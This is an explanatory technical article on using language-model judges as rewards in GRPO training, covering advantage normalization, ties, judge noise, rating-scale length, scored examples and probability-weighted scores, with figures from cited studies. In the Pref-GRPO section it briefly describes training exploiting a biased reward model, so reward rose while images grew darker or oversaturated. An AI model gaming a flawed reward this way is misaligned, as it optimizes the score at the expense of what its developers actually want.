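Dividing by the standard deviation makes up for a compressed score only when that score is the whole reward. If a developer adds the score to another reward, the division applies to the sum, and the part that varies more has more influence. Suppose half of the reward for a piece of code comes from a test (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and half from a judge's 1–10 rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the judge gives only 7, 8 or 9, its half of the reward varies by at most 0.11, while the test's half varies by 0.5. A passing answer rated 7 earns 0.83, and a failing answer rated 9 earns 0.44. Although the judge's rating has half of the nominal weight, it only affects the order of answers with the same test result.

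If the judge gives every answer in a group the same rating, the rating doesn't affect the advantages. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a lemma that if each reward in a group is r_i = c + s_i, where c is the same for the whole group, the advantages computed from r are identical to those computed from s alone. Adding c to every reward raises the mean by c, so the difference between each reward and the mean stays the same. The standard deviation depends only on those differences, so it doesn't change either.

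Han and colleagues also found a judge that gave nearly constant scores in practice. They train a model to write a plan for a coding problem, which a second, fixed model then turns into code. Half of the reward is the test result. The other half is a quality score for the plan multiplied by its *uplift*, which is how much more often the second model succeeds with the plan than without it. In one version, Qwen2.5-7B gave the quality score on a scale from 0 to 10, with one decimal place allowed. It gave the maximum score to 573 of the 600 samples in a training log.

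Here the judge's score multiplies the uplift, so a score that is always 1 leaves the uplift unchanged. By the lemma, the success rate without a plan also cancels, because it is the same for every plan for a given problem. What remains is the second model's success with the plan, measured several times. That is close to training on test results alone, and the results were similar. The version with the judge solved 51.5% of problems across four coding benchmarks, and the version trained only on test results solved 52.3%. Han and colleagues reached 54.9% when they replaced the judge with a reward model that they had trained to tell good reasoning from slightly flawed reasoning on the same problem.

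The judge in this experiment was small and the first two results differ by less than one point, so they aren't good evidence that a constant judge does harm. They do fit the lemma's prediction that it has no effect. A short scale didn't cause the nearly constant scores, since the judge could give 101 values and almost always gave the highest.

### How division enlarges noise

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels compression, but it also enlarges the judge's errors. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the judge gives seven of them an 8 and one, by chance, a 9. The mean is 8.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the 9 gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65 (exactly √7). No advantage in a group of G answers can be larger than √(G − 1), and a single answer that differs from an otherwise tied group always reaches this limit, however small the gap. The answer rated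 9 therefore gets a larger advantage than the best answer in the earlier example, whose advantage was 1.52 based on its true quality and 2 based on its rating. In a group of 16, the advantage would be 3.87.

These errors can be common. If each rating of the eight equal answers departs from the usual score 20% of the time, independently of the others, only about 17% of groups still get identical scores. In another 34%, exactly one rating departs, and that answer gets the largest possible push, up or down. In the remaining half, two or more depart. Every non-zero advantage in these groups is wrong, because the answers are equally good. Even the most consistent judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested departed from their usual score at least 20% of the time, so the assumed rate is not pessimistic.

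Random errors cancel out over many groups, because a stray 9 is as likely to fall on one of these equal answers as on another. They make training slower and less steady but don't bias it. Consistent errors are more dangerous because they accumulate. If the judge gives the extra point slightly more often to longer answers, each group pushes the model a little towards longer answers.

How often noise reverses an advantage depends on how large it is compared with the real differences. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive the probability that an answer's advantage has the correct sign:

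P(correct sign) = Φ( gap / (σ √(1 − 1/G)) )

The gap is the distance between the answer's true quality and the group's true mean, σ is the standard deviation of the judge's errors, and G is the number of answers in the group. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The formula assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for every answer, which is only roughly true of whole-number ratings.

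With errors of half a point in the eight-answer example, the answer worth 8.6 gets a positive advantage 90% of the time, the one worth 8.4 about 80%, and the one worth 8.1 only 58%. A larger group doesn't help, because most of the error is in the answer's own rating and not in the group mean. As G grows, the percentage for the answer worth 8.4 falls slightly, to 79%.

Half a point may underestimate a judge's error. Zheng and colleagues wrote 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and produced 55 variants of each that changed the wording, order or layout but not the content. Three judges rated them from 1 to 10, with decimals allowed. For medium and good plans, the variance of the scores across variants of one plan averaged 0.59 for two travellers and 1.10 for eight, which correspond to errors of about 0.77 and 1.05 points. With an error of 0.77 points, the advantage of the answer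 worth 8.4 would have the correct sign 71% of the time.

One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave identical text the same score, but its scores changed when the wording did. A developer who tested it only by repeating the same call would have concluded that it had no noise. The plans it scored had to satisfy people with conflicting wishes, so judges may be more consistent on simpler tasks.

A model can still learn from advantage estimates this noisy, which have the correct sign 70% of the time, as long as the errors don't all point the same way. When Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a judge's holistic rating, the model's score for overall usefulness to the group rose from 6.17 to 6.50 on new travel tasks, but its fairness score fell from 48.1 to 46.4.

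### The "illusory advantage"

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes a failure in training image generators to the division. Learned reward models scored several images made from the same prompt. The images looked alike, so their scores were close together, and the division turned tiny gaps into large advantages, an effect the paper calls *illusory advantage*. As training went on, the reward kept rising while the images got worse. They became unnaturally dark with one reward model, and their colours became too strong with another.

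The advantage is A_i = Δr_i / σ, where Δr_i is a score's difference from the group mean and σ is the group's standard deviation. Since σ is the same for the whole group, 1/σ can be moved to the front of the gradient, which is the direction and size of the update. This has been used to argue that the gradient grows as σ shrinks, but that is true only if the differences Δr_i stay the same. In a group with compressed scores, they shrink along with σ, and the average squared advantage is 1 at any nonzero spread. The division therefore gives a tightly clustered group the same weight as any other group, even when the differences between its scores are mostly noise.

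The damaged images are weaker evidence against the division than they seem. Random errors wouldn't keep favouring dark images, so a steady drift towards them suggests a consistent bias in the reward model, which training can exploit with or without the division. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that shrinking or capping the advantages would only slow the drift, because the policy would still be optimizing a flawed score. Removing the division would likewise reduce the influence of clustered groups but leave the bias in the reward. Their remedy replaces the scores with the results of direct comparisons between images but keeps the division, so it doesn't test whether the division caused the damage.

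The problem also differs when the judge gives whole numbers. A learned reward model can give eight similar images eight slightly different scores, such as 3.01 and 3.02, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences. A judge limited to whole numbers would tie most such answers. The smallest non-zero standard deviation its ratings can have in a group of eight is 0.33 points, as with seven 8s and a 9. Rounding therefore removes the smallest noise along with the smallest real differences. Noise remains in answers near the boundary between two ratings, where a tiny change in the judge's assessment moves the rating by a whole point.

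### Training with and without the division

Li and colleagues explain when the division should help and when it should hurt. They treat each reward as a true value plus random noise, so the variance of a group's rewards is roughly the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points on two prompts. If the true values have a standard deviation of 2 points on the first prompt and 0.2 points on the second, noise makes up 6% of the variance on the first and 86% on the second. With the division, both prompts have the same weight in training. Without it, the squared advantages are about 15 times as large on the first prompt, so the prompt with more informative scores has more influence on training.

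To test this, they trained the same Llama model with and without the division, using 10,000 real user prompts, eight answers to each and a learned reward model. They repeated the comparison with two rewards that also favour variety. One multiplies the quality score by the share of an answer's four-word phrases that appear in no other answer in the group, and the other multiplies it by how many of the other answers differ in meaning. GPT-4o graded the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, and on creative writing prompts from ArenaHard. Each cell of the table gives the result with the division, then without it.

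| Reward | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Creative writing wins | Different answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual phrases | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results. The evidence is good but not conclusive. The margins of error on the creative writing results are about three or four points either way, so the intervals for 61.1% and 68.1% overlap slightly. Removing the division also changes the average size of the updates, which can affect results on its own. The rewards came from a learned model with finely graded scores. A judge that gives whole numbers would already have turned many of the smallest differences into ties, so removing the division may help less.

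The case for keeping the division is strongest when the rewards are reliable. Suppose a program checks eight answers to a hard mathematics problem and finds one correct. That answer gets an advantage of √7, the same as the stray 9, but here the large push is justified because the policy has found a rare solution that training should reinforce. If four of the eight answers were correct, each correct answer would get only +1. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5, so the rare solution would stand out less.

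Li and colleagues predict that the division helps with reliable rewards like these, but it made little difference in their tests on competition mathematics, where a program marked each answer right or wrong. Their results do support removing it when scores are noisy and close together.

A developer can estimate which case applies by comparing, on the same prompts, how much the judge's scores for one answer vary across repeated calls and rewordings with how much its scores vary between answers. If the two are about equal, most of the differences that the division enlarges are noise.

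Another option is to divide by a standard deviation taken from many groups instead of one, as in the method based on past rewards described above. If past ratings averaged 8 with a standard deviation of 1, a single 9 among seven 8s would get an advantage of +1 instead of 2.65, and the 8s would get zero. The drawback is that the average of past rewards ignores how hard each prompt is. On a difficult prompt where the best answer earns a 6 and the rest earn 5s, the best answer would get −2, so training would discourage it when it should reinforce it.

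## What a longer scale changes

The simplest way to break ties is to give the judge more values, by replacing a 1–5 scale with 1–10 or 0–100, or by allowing decimals. This takes a small change to the prompt and no extra judge calls. Ties usually become less common, even though judges leave many of the new values unused. GPT-5, for example, used about 20 of the 101 values on a 0–100 scale. The benefit depends on whether the judge puts the newly separated answers in the right order.

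### Where the broken ties go

Girrbach and colleagues had twelve judges rate the same pairs of answers on both a 1–5 and a 1–10 scale, so changes in the strict and lenient agreement rates show what happens to ties when the scale gets longer. The rise in strict agreement is the share of pairs that moved into the order GPT-4 preferred, and the fall in lenient agreement is the share that moved into the opposite order. These two changes add up to the fall in ties.

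For Llama 70B, strict agreement rose from 50.1% to 61.2% and lenient agreement fell from 92.6% to 88.3%. Ties therefore fell by 15.4 points, of which 11.1 became correct and 4.3 became wrong. For InternLM2.5 20B, ties fell by 35.2 points, but 17.4 became correct and 17.8 became wrong, about the same as breaking those ties at random. The table includes two more judges.

| Judge | Tied on 1–5 | Tied on 1–10 | Became correct | Became wrong | Share of broken ties that came out right |
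|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% | 11.1 points | 4.3 points | 72% |
| Phi-4 14B | 62.2% | 39.7% | 13.3 points | 9.2 points | 59% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 33.8% | 17.4 points | 17.8 points | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 51.8% | 44.2% | 3.2 points | 4.4 points | 42% |

Phi-4 did somewhat better than chance. Qwen2.5 70B hardly used the extra values to separate answers, and it broke slightly more ties incorrectly than correctly. That difference is 1.2 points, or about 60 of the 5,000 pairs, which chance could explain.

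The average tie rate across all twelve judges fell from 53% on the 1–5 scale to 36% on the 1–10 scale. Of that 17.6-point drop, 9.4 points became correct judgments and 8.2 became wrong ones, so about 53% of the broken ties came out right. If a coin flip broke the ties on each scale, the judges would agree with GPT-4 on an average of 60.4% of pairs with the 1–5 scale and 61.0% with the 1–10 scale. Llama 70B gained the most by this measure, from about 71% to 75%.

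A longer scale can therefore reduce ties without adding information about quality. On the 1–10 scale, InternLM2.5 and Selene 70B have almost the same tie rate, 33.8% and 34.0%. But when Selene gives two answers different scores, it agrees with GPT-4 about which is better 85% of the time, compared with only 52% for InternLM2.5. For InternLM2.5, the longer scale had much the same effect as adding a random decimal to each score.

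Each extra level helps even a good judge less, because the pairs it still ties are mostly the ones it finds hardest to tell apart. Llama 70B correctly ordered about 87% of the pairs it separated on the 1–5 scale, but only about 72% of the tied pairs that the longer scale separated. Suppose a judge's impression of each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the judge can report that impression with unlimited decimals. It will never tie two answers, and it will correctly order 92% of pairs that are a full point apart, 76% of pairs half a point apart and 56% of pairs a tenth of a point apart. Whole numbers already separate most answers that differ by a point, so the decimals mainly affect pairs on which the judge is close to guessing.

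The table shows only net changes. Llama 70B probably ordered some pairs correctly on the shorter scale but tied or reversed them on the longer one. Because the judges sampled their ratings with some randomness, some pairs would have moved between correct, tied and reversed even if the scale had stayed the same. The 1–10 prompt also describes ten levels instead of five, so the two conditions differ in more than the number of values.

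The reference also matters because it records GPT-4's preferences, not people's. Part of the even split for the weaker judges may come from equally good answers that should have stayed tied.

### From ten levels to a hundred

An older experiment found a gain from a somewhat longer scale and a loss from a much longer one. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate news summaries that experts had already rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They compared the two sets of ratings with Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs of summaries that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the average τ over the four qualities.

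| Scale | Possible values | Agreement with experts (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 | 0.339 |
| 1–5, with "weak" or "strong" added | 13 | 0.369 |
| 1–5, in steps of a third | 13 | 0.413 |
| 1–10 | 10 | 0.428 |
| 1–100 | 100 | 0.383 |

Breaking ties at random wouldn't raise τ on average, because it would create as many wrong orders as right ones. The rise from 0.339 to 0.428 therefore suggests that GPT-4 could distinguish between many of the summaries it tied on the five-point scale. The two 13-value scales gave different results even though they can express exactly the same scores, so the way the judge has to write the score also matters.

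The 1–100 scale may have done worse partly because GPT-4 used far fewer than a hundred levels. In 64,000 ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, most scores were between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers, and 90 and 95 were far more common than 92. A judge that gives only multiples of five from 70 to 100 has seven possible scores, fewer than on the 1–10 scale. The 1–100 scale had the best result of the five for coherence (0.463) but the worst for fluency (0.308), so a scale that suits one kind of judgement may not suit another.

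These were 2023 models, but later models also favor certain numbers. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, trace this to *alignment*, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and match people's preferences. They compared four small open models before and after alignment on tasks such as rating translations from 0 to 9. The aligned models' scores often clustered around 8, even for language pairs where the human scores were spread differently.

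Sato and colleagues tried a higher sampling temperature, a correction to the output distribution and a different score range. Changing the range worked best, though they call it a heuristic and treat the range as a setting to tune. They don't recommend going back to unaligned models, whose scores are more spread out but generally agree less with people's. On English–German translations, alignment made Qwen 2 7B's scores far more sharply peaked, but their correlation with human scores rose from 0.33 to 0.38.

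Changing the numbers on a scale can alter the result even if it adds no levels. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 judges were sensitive to shifts in the score range when rating summaries. Related models had similar biases, so Fujinuma could offset one model's output against another's, which improved correlation with human ratings by up to 11.7% in relative terms. Moving from a 1–5 to a 1–10 scale therefore changes both the number of levels and the numbers the judge can choose from.

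### Agreement with people on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

The most careful comparison of scales against human ratings favours the shortest scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked twelve graduate students to rate 150 items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. The items included 25 from each of six benchmarks, which covered sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, general questions and news summaries. Each student rated every item on every scale, with sessions on the same material about a week or more apart to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores. Six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same items.

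The main measure was the *intraclass correlation* (ICC) between the twelve people's average scores and the six judges' average scores. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than disagreement between raters. An ICC of 1 means that the two averages match on every item. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls if one group scores consistently higher than the other. The second measure was the average gap between the two groups' averages, as a percentage of the scale's length.

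| Scale | Agreement between people and judges (ICC) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is too small to rely on. With 150 items, the margin of error on an ICC of 0.85 is about ±0.04 by the usual approximation, three times the difference between those two scales. The 0–10 scale did worst, so agreement doesn't simply fall as the scale gets longer. The best scale also varied by task. The 0–100 scale was best for sentence similarity and 0–10 for the general questions of MT-Bench, but these results are noisy because each benchmark has only 25 items. For four of the six judges, including GPT-4o, the ICCs on 0–5 and 0–100 were within 0.02 of each other. DeepSeek did better on 0–5 (0.696 against 0.624) and Mistral on 0–100 (0.643 against 0.596).

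The experiment also doesn't show that fewer levels are better. It varied the size of the numbers but let people and judges use fractions on every scale, so the number of levels wasn't fixed. The MT-Bench prompt, for example, allows one decimal place on the 0–5 scale, which makes 51 possible values, about five times as many as a whole-number 1–10 scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a 0–5 scale because recent work reported it as the best "discrete" scale for agreement between people and models, but "discrete" doesn't describe these ratings, which could be fractions.

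The scale whose scores agree best with people's ratings can still produce many ties, because agreement across varied items depends mostly on telling good items from bad ones. Suppose people rate two answers to an easy question 4.2 and 3.8, two answers to a harder one 3.2 and 2.8, and two answers to a very hard one 1.1 and 0.9. A judge that gives 4 and 4, 3 and 3, and 1 and 1 has an ICC of about 0.99 with those ratings, but it ties every pair of answers to the same question, so GRPO would learn nothing from its scores. GPT-5's scores matched the reference labels better overall than within prompts for the same reason.

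Averaging hides ties as well. If six judges each give whole numbers, their mean can take many more values than any single judge's score, but a training run usually has one judge. The ICC is also lower when a judge consistently scores half a point too high, which has no effect on GRPO's advantages as long as the scores don't round differently. For training, it matters more how well a scale orders several answers to one prompt, which the 0–5 result doesn't measure.

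Li, Zhao and colleagues also compared each judge's scores across the three scales, after converting them all to a range from 0 to 1. If scale length changed only the precision of a rating, the scores should have matched closely. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was about 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for the open-ended questions in MT-Bench, where Mistral's was only 0.48. So on such questions, the kind for which developers most need a judge, a new scale can change how highly a judge rates an answer as well as how precisely.

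### Where the five-point habit comes from

Short scales come from research on people. The Likert scale is named after Rensis Likert, who published a technique for measuring attitudes in 1932, and questionnaire designers still commonly use five or seven categories. In 2000, Preston and Colman looked for the best number of categories based on reliability, validity, how well a scale separates respondents, and which scales respondents preferred. In 2008, Dawes compared 5-, 7- and 10-point scales, and Lozano and colleagues studied how the number of categories affects reliability and validity. Li, Zhao and colleagues cite all of this work as evidence that the choice of scale can significantly change how people rate.

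But Li, Zhao and colleagues also cite studies in which people who graded machine-written text agreed with each other more on continuous or fine scales than on coarse Likert or yes/no ones.

The habit carried over to judges partly because of the data researchers use to test them. All the single-rating benchmarks Girrbach and colleagues used have reference ratings from 1 to 5, so a judge that uses the same scale is easy to check. They acknowledge that this favours the ordinary five-point judge over the alternatives they propose.

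The reasons for keeping a scale short may not apply equally to a model. A person who rates a hundred answers in a row has to remember what a 63 meant an hour earlier, and a shorter scale makes that easier. A model that rates each answer in a separate call doesn't get tired, but it also can't look back at the last answer it gave a 7, so its interpretation of a 7 depends only on the prompt and its training.

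### Showing the judge scored examples

One way to fix the meaning of the numbers is to use an *anchored scale*, which puts scored examples in the prompt, such as a poor answer with a 2, a middling one with a 5 and an excellent one with a 9. The examples are meant to spread the judge's scores by leading it to place each new answer between them, but there is little direct evidence that this happens.

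The closest test is in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026). GPT-5.4 rated four answers to each of about 1,700 prompts from 1 to 10, and a prompt counted as correct only if the best answer alone had the highest score. Without examples, the model got 71.7% of prompts right (margin of error 2.1 points), and 20.4% ended in a tie. Lail and Markham then added an example from a different prompt, with a score that the same model had given it.

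| Example in the prompt | Prompts right |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A good answer | 72.4% |
| A good answer from another category | 72.4% |
| A good and a bad answer | 72.8% |
| A bad answer | 73.8% |

All four versions beat the baseline, but by no more than its margin of error. When Lail and Markham averaged eight ratings per answer, the examples made no difference.

Lail and Markham don't report tie rates for the versions with examples. Because a tie counts as wrong, breaking ties should raise the result, even if they are broken at random. If the best answer had shared first place with one other in every tied prompt, coin flips would have added about 10 points. The examples added 0.7 to 2.1 points, so they probably either broke few ties or broke many of them the wrong way. Lail and Markham suggest that the bad example may have worked best because the judge can more easily tell a decent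 answer from a poor one, but the differences between versions are too small to establish this. The experiment didn't test a full set of low, middle and high examples, or examples scored by people.

Adding one sentence about what to look for, such as whether the reasoning in a mathematics answer is valid, had a slightly larger effect, raising the share of correct prompts to 74.7% and cutting ties to 17.4%. The sentence specifies which differences matter, whereas a scored answer to another question mainly shows what level of quality goes with a number.

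Including a correct answer to the question in the judge's prompt, as a reference, can spread scores much further. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated known-correct and known-wrong answers on a 1–5 scale. Without the reference, correct answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. With it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, a gap of 3.30. This separates right answers from wrong ones more widely, but it doesn't necessarily separate good answers from each other. If the ratings are whole numbers, an average of 4.90 means that at least 90% of the ratings for correct answers were 5s, so most pairs of correct answers would tie.

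Scored examples can also shift scores without spreading them out. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the score attached to a reference answer substantially affected the distribution of a judge's ratings, while changing the order or labels of the scoring levels generally had less effect. Numbers already in the text can also pull later ones towards them. When Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-4 for several ratings of a summary in one reply, its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human ratings. An example with a 9 attached might therefore raise the scores of a whole response group. An equal rise for every answer would not affect GRPO, but a rise that pushed several answers to the top of the scale would create new ties.

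## Probability-weighted and averaged scores

Before a language model writes a number, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, and ignores the rest. Two answers can therefore both get an 8 even though the next most probable score was 9 for one and 7 for the other.

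Suppose that for answer A the judge gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the ratings 7, 8 and 9, and that for answer B it gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most probable rating is 8 in both cases, so the answers tie. The *probability-weighted score* is the average of all the possible ratings, each weighted by its probability:

score = Σ k · p(k)

The probability-weighted score is 0.1 × 7 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 = 8.2 for answer A and 7.8 for answer B. The difference breaks the tie without a longer scale or a second call to the judge.

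*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed this method for grading summaries and chatbot replies. The prompt describes the task and criteria, lists evaluation steps that the model wrote once for the whole task, and asks for a rating on a form. Liu and colleagues wanted to fix two problems with written ratings. One number often dominated, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale, and the models usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals.

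In Liu and colleagues' tests, weighting helped a weak judge much more than a strong one. On news summaries, it raised GPT-3.5's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401, but GPT-4's only from 0.502 to 0.514. It lowered GPT-4's Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to τ counting ties neither for nor against a judge, so a judge that ties the hard pairs can get a higher τ than one that tries to rank them.

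### Getting usable probabilities

The formula requires the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial services hide or show only in part. GPT-4 didn't provide them in 2023, so Liu and colleagues drew 20 ratings for each summary and used how often each rating appeared as an estimate of its probability. OpenAI's interface later gave the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough for a ten-point scale but not always for a long one. Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 99 in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), and the ratings among those 20 tokens accounted for only about 88–90% of the probability.

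The code should then divide by whatever probability the valid ratings do hold, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does in its version of the formula:

score = Σ k · p(k) / Σ p(k)

Many printed versions of the formula leave out the division by the total probability of the valid ratings. One is in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to rate how well answers fit human values on a scale from 0 to 100. Leaving out the division makes no difference if the valid ratings have all the probability, but otherwise it can give different scores to answers with the same average rating. If two answers both average 80 over their valid ratings, but those ratings have 95% of the probability for one answer and 85% for the other, the undivided scores are 76 and 68.

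Code can misread the rating 10 because some models write it as two tokens, "1" and "0". Suppose a judge gives an excellent answer a 10 with probability 0.6, a 9 with probability 0.3 and an 8 with probability 0.1. Its weighted score should be 9.5. If the code looks only at the next token and reads "1" as a rating of 1, the score is 4.1, lower than a mediocre answer's. The code should instead multiply the probability of "1" by the probability that "0" follows it, which takes a second decoding step. Wang and colleagues use a 1–9 scale for most of their tests, which avoids the problem because every rating is a single digit.

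Weighted scores also require the judge to be about to write its rating when the code reads the probabilities. Girrbach and colleagues got no usable weighted scores from Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge, because it didn't follow the instruction to output only the rating. Wang and colleagues got usable scores from it by starting its reply with words such as "Rating A:", so that a number would come next. The prompt was therefore at least partly responsible for the failure.

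### A judge that reasons first

Reasoning before the rating makes the judge's probabilities much less informative, because the reasoning has usually settled the rating before the judge writes it. On the 1–9 scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probability distribution over ratings for one answer averaged about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 points after a short explanation. With nearly all the probability on one rating, the weighted score is almost the same as the written one.

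The uncertainty is still there, but it has moved to a place where the token probabilities don't show it:

variance of the rating = average variance after one line of reasoning + variance between lines of reasoning

Suppose a judge detects a factual error in half of its attempts at grading an answer. It puts almost all the probability on a 5 when it detects the error and on a 9 when it doesn't. Its average rating is 7, but the probability-weighted score from any single attempt is close to 5 or 9.

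Wang and colleagues compared the two ways of taking a rating, with and without reasoning, on four judges. The table shows how often each judge preferred the better answer on RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 human-checked answer pairs. A tie counts as half a correct choice.

| Judge | Most probable rating, with reasoning | Weighted score, with reasoning | Most probable rating, no reasoning | Weighted score, no reasoning |
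|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Weighting helped every judge, and it helped more without reasoning. With weighting, GPT-4o did about equally well with or without reasoning, while the smaller judges did clearly better without it. But the researchers tried only one reasoning prompt, which asked for a short explanation, so the result may not apply to judges that reason at length.

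Almost all of the weighted score's gain in accuracy came from ties. When GPT-4o graded without reasoning, its most probable ratings tied 17% of pairs, and the weighted score favored the better answer in 72% of them. Random guessing would be right in 50%, so breaking these ties accounts for about 3.7 points (17% × 22) of the 4.0-point gain. For Llama, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. On pairs that weren't tied, the accuracy of the two methods differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

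On MT-Bench, the probability-weighted score ranked 62% of GPT-4o's tied pairs correctly and 71% of Llama's. In Girrbach and colleagues' comparison of scales, a longer scale broke some ties, but only about 53% of them correctly. The judges and answer pairs differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a judge's probabilities are often better evidence about a tied pair than a score written on a longer scale.

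### Mean, median and mode on a longer scale

The weighted score is the mean of the judge's probability distribution over ratings, and the most probable rating is its mode. Wang and colleagues also tried the median (the rating that splits the probability in half) and the mean rounded to a whole number. They repeated the test on a 1–99 scale. The table gives the RewardBench results for judging without reasoning.

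| Method | GPT-4o, 1–9 | GPT-4o, 1–99 | Llama 3.1 8B, 1–9 | Llama 3.1 8B, 1–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 81.7% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Median | 84.6% | 85.2% | 73.6% | 76.5% |
| Rounded mean | 85.2% | 86.5% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 86.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |

The longer scale helped the median and the rounded mean because it gave them more values to take. It cut the rounded mean's tie rate from 16% to 3% for GPT-4o and from 26% to 7% for Llama. The unrounded mean, which doesn't need the extra values, stayed level for Llama and fell by 1.3 points for GPT-4o, possibly in part because the interface hid some of the probability on the longer scale.

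Adding 90 values to the scale did not improve the mode, and GPT-4o's modes tied slightly more often on the longer scale, 20% of the time instead of 17%. This is probably because the model favors round numbers. On the 1–99 scale, GPT-4o gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and each number next to a multiple of five 0.002, so the mode was usually a multiple of five.

This also makes the mode unstable. Suppose a judge gives 40% probability to a rating of 70, 22% to 80 and 38% to 90. If three percentage points move from 70 to 90, the mode jumps from 70 to 90 but the mean rises by only 0.6. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if a judge has an underlying continuous opinion that the scale rounds, the median is off by at most half a level and the rounded mean by at most one, while the mode can be off by any amount.

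Changing the scale sometimes changed which answer won. With the mean, the winner changed in about 8% of GPT-4o's pairs and 4% of Llama's. With the mode, the figures were 15% and 20%, but these also count pairs that moved into or out of a tie.

A cautious variant lowers each mean according to how far the judge's probability spreads below it, so an answer loses points if the judge assigns some probability to very low scores. It improved accuracy by about half a point for both judges, which is too small a gain to treat as important.

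### "Yes" probabilities and probes

Girrbach and colleagues tested three ways to get a score from a judge without using its written rating:

- the probability-weighted score on a 1–10 scale;
- the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether an answer is good;
- a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts quality from the judge's *activations*, the internal values a network computes as it processes text.

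Probes need training data. Girrbach and colleagues trained one version on pairs of chosen and rejected answers and another on answers from strong and weak models, assuming the stronger model's answer was better. They compared all three methods with ordinary written ratings on ten sets of answer pairs, breaking the written ratings' ties at random. The table shows average accuracy, using the probes trained on chosen and rejected answers.

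| Judge | Written 1–10 rating | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

The weighted score raised accuracy by roughly 4 to 6 points for the first three judges. Because the baseline already breaks ties at random, this gain reflects real information and not just fewer ties. The gain varied by benchmark: Llama's accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.85 on RewardBench-2, but only from 0.65 to 0.67 on MT-Bench and from 0.73 to 0.75 on the Tülu pairs, which come from the same dataset as the tie rates given earlier. Llama tied 27% of the Tülu pairs on the 1–10 scale. If the weighted score left the order of the other pairs unchanged, a two-point gain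 means it ordered roughly 57% of the tied pairs correctly, or between 54% and 61% allowing for rounding in the published figures.

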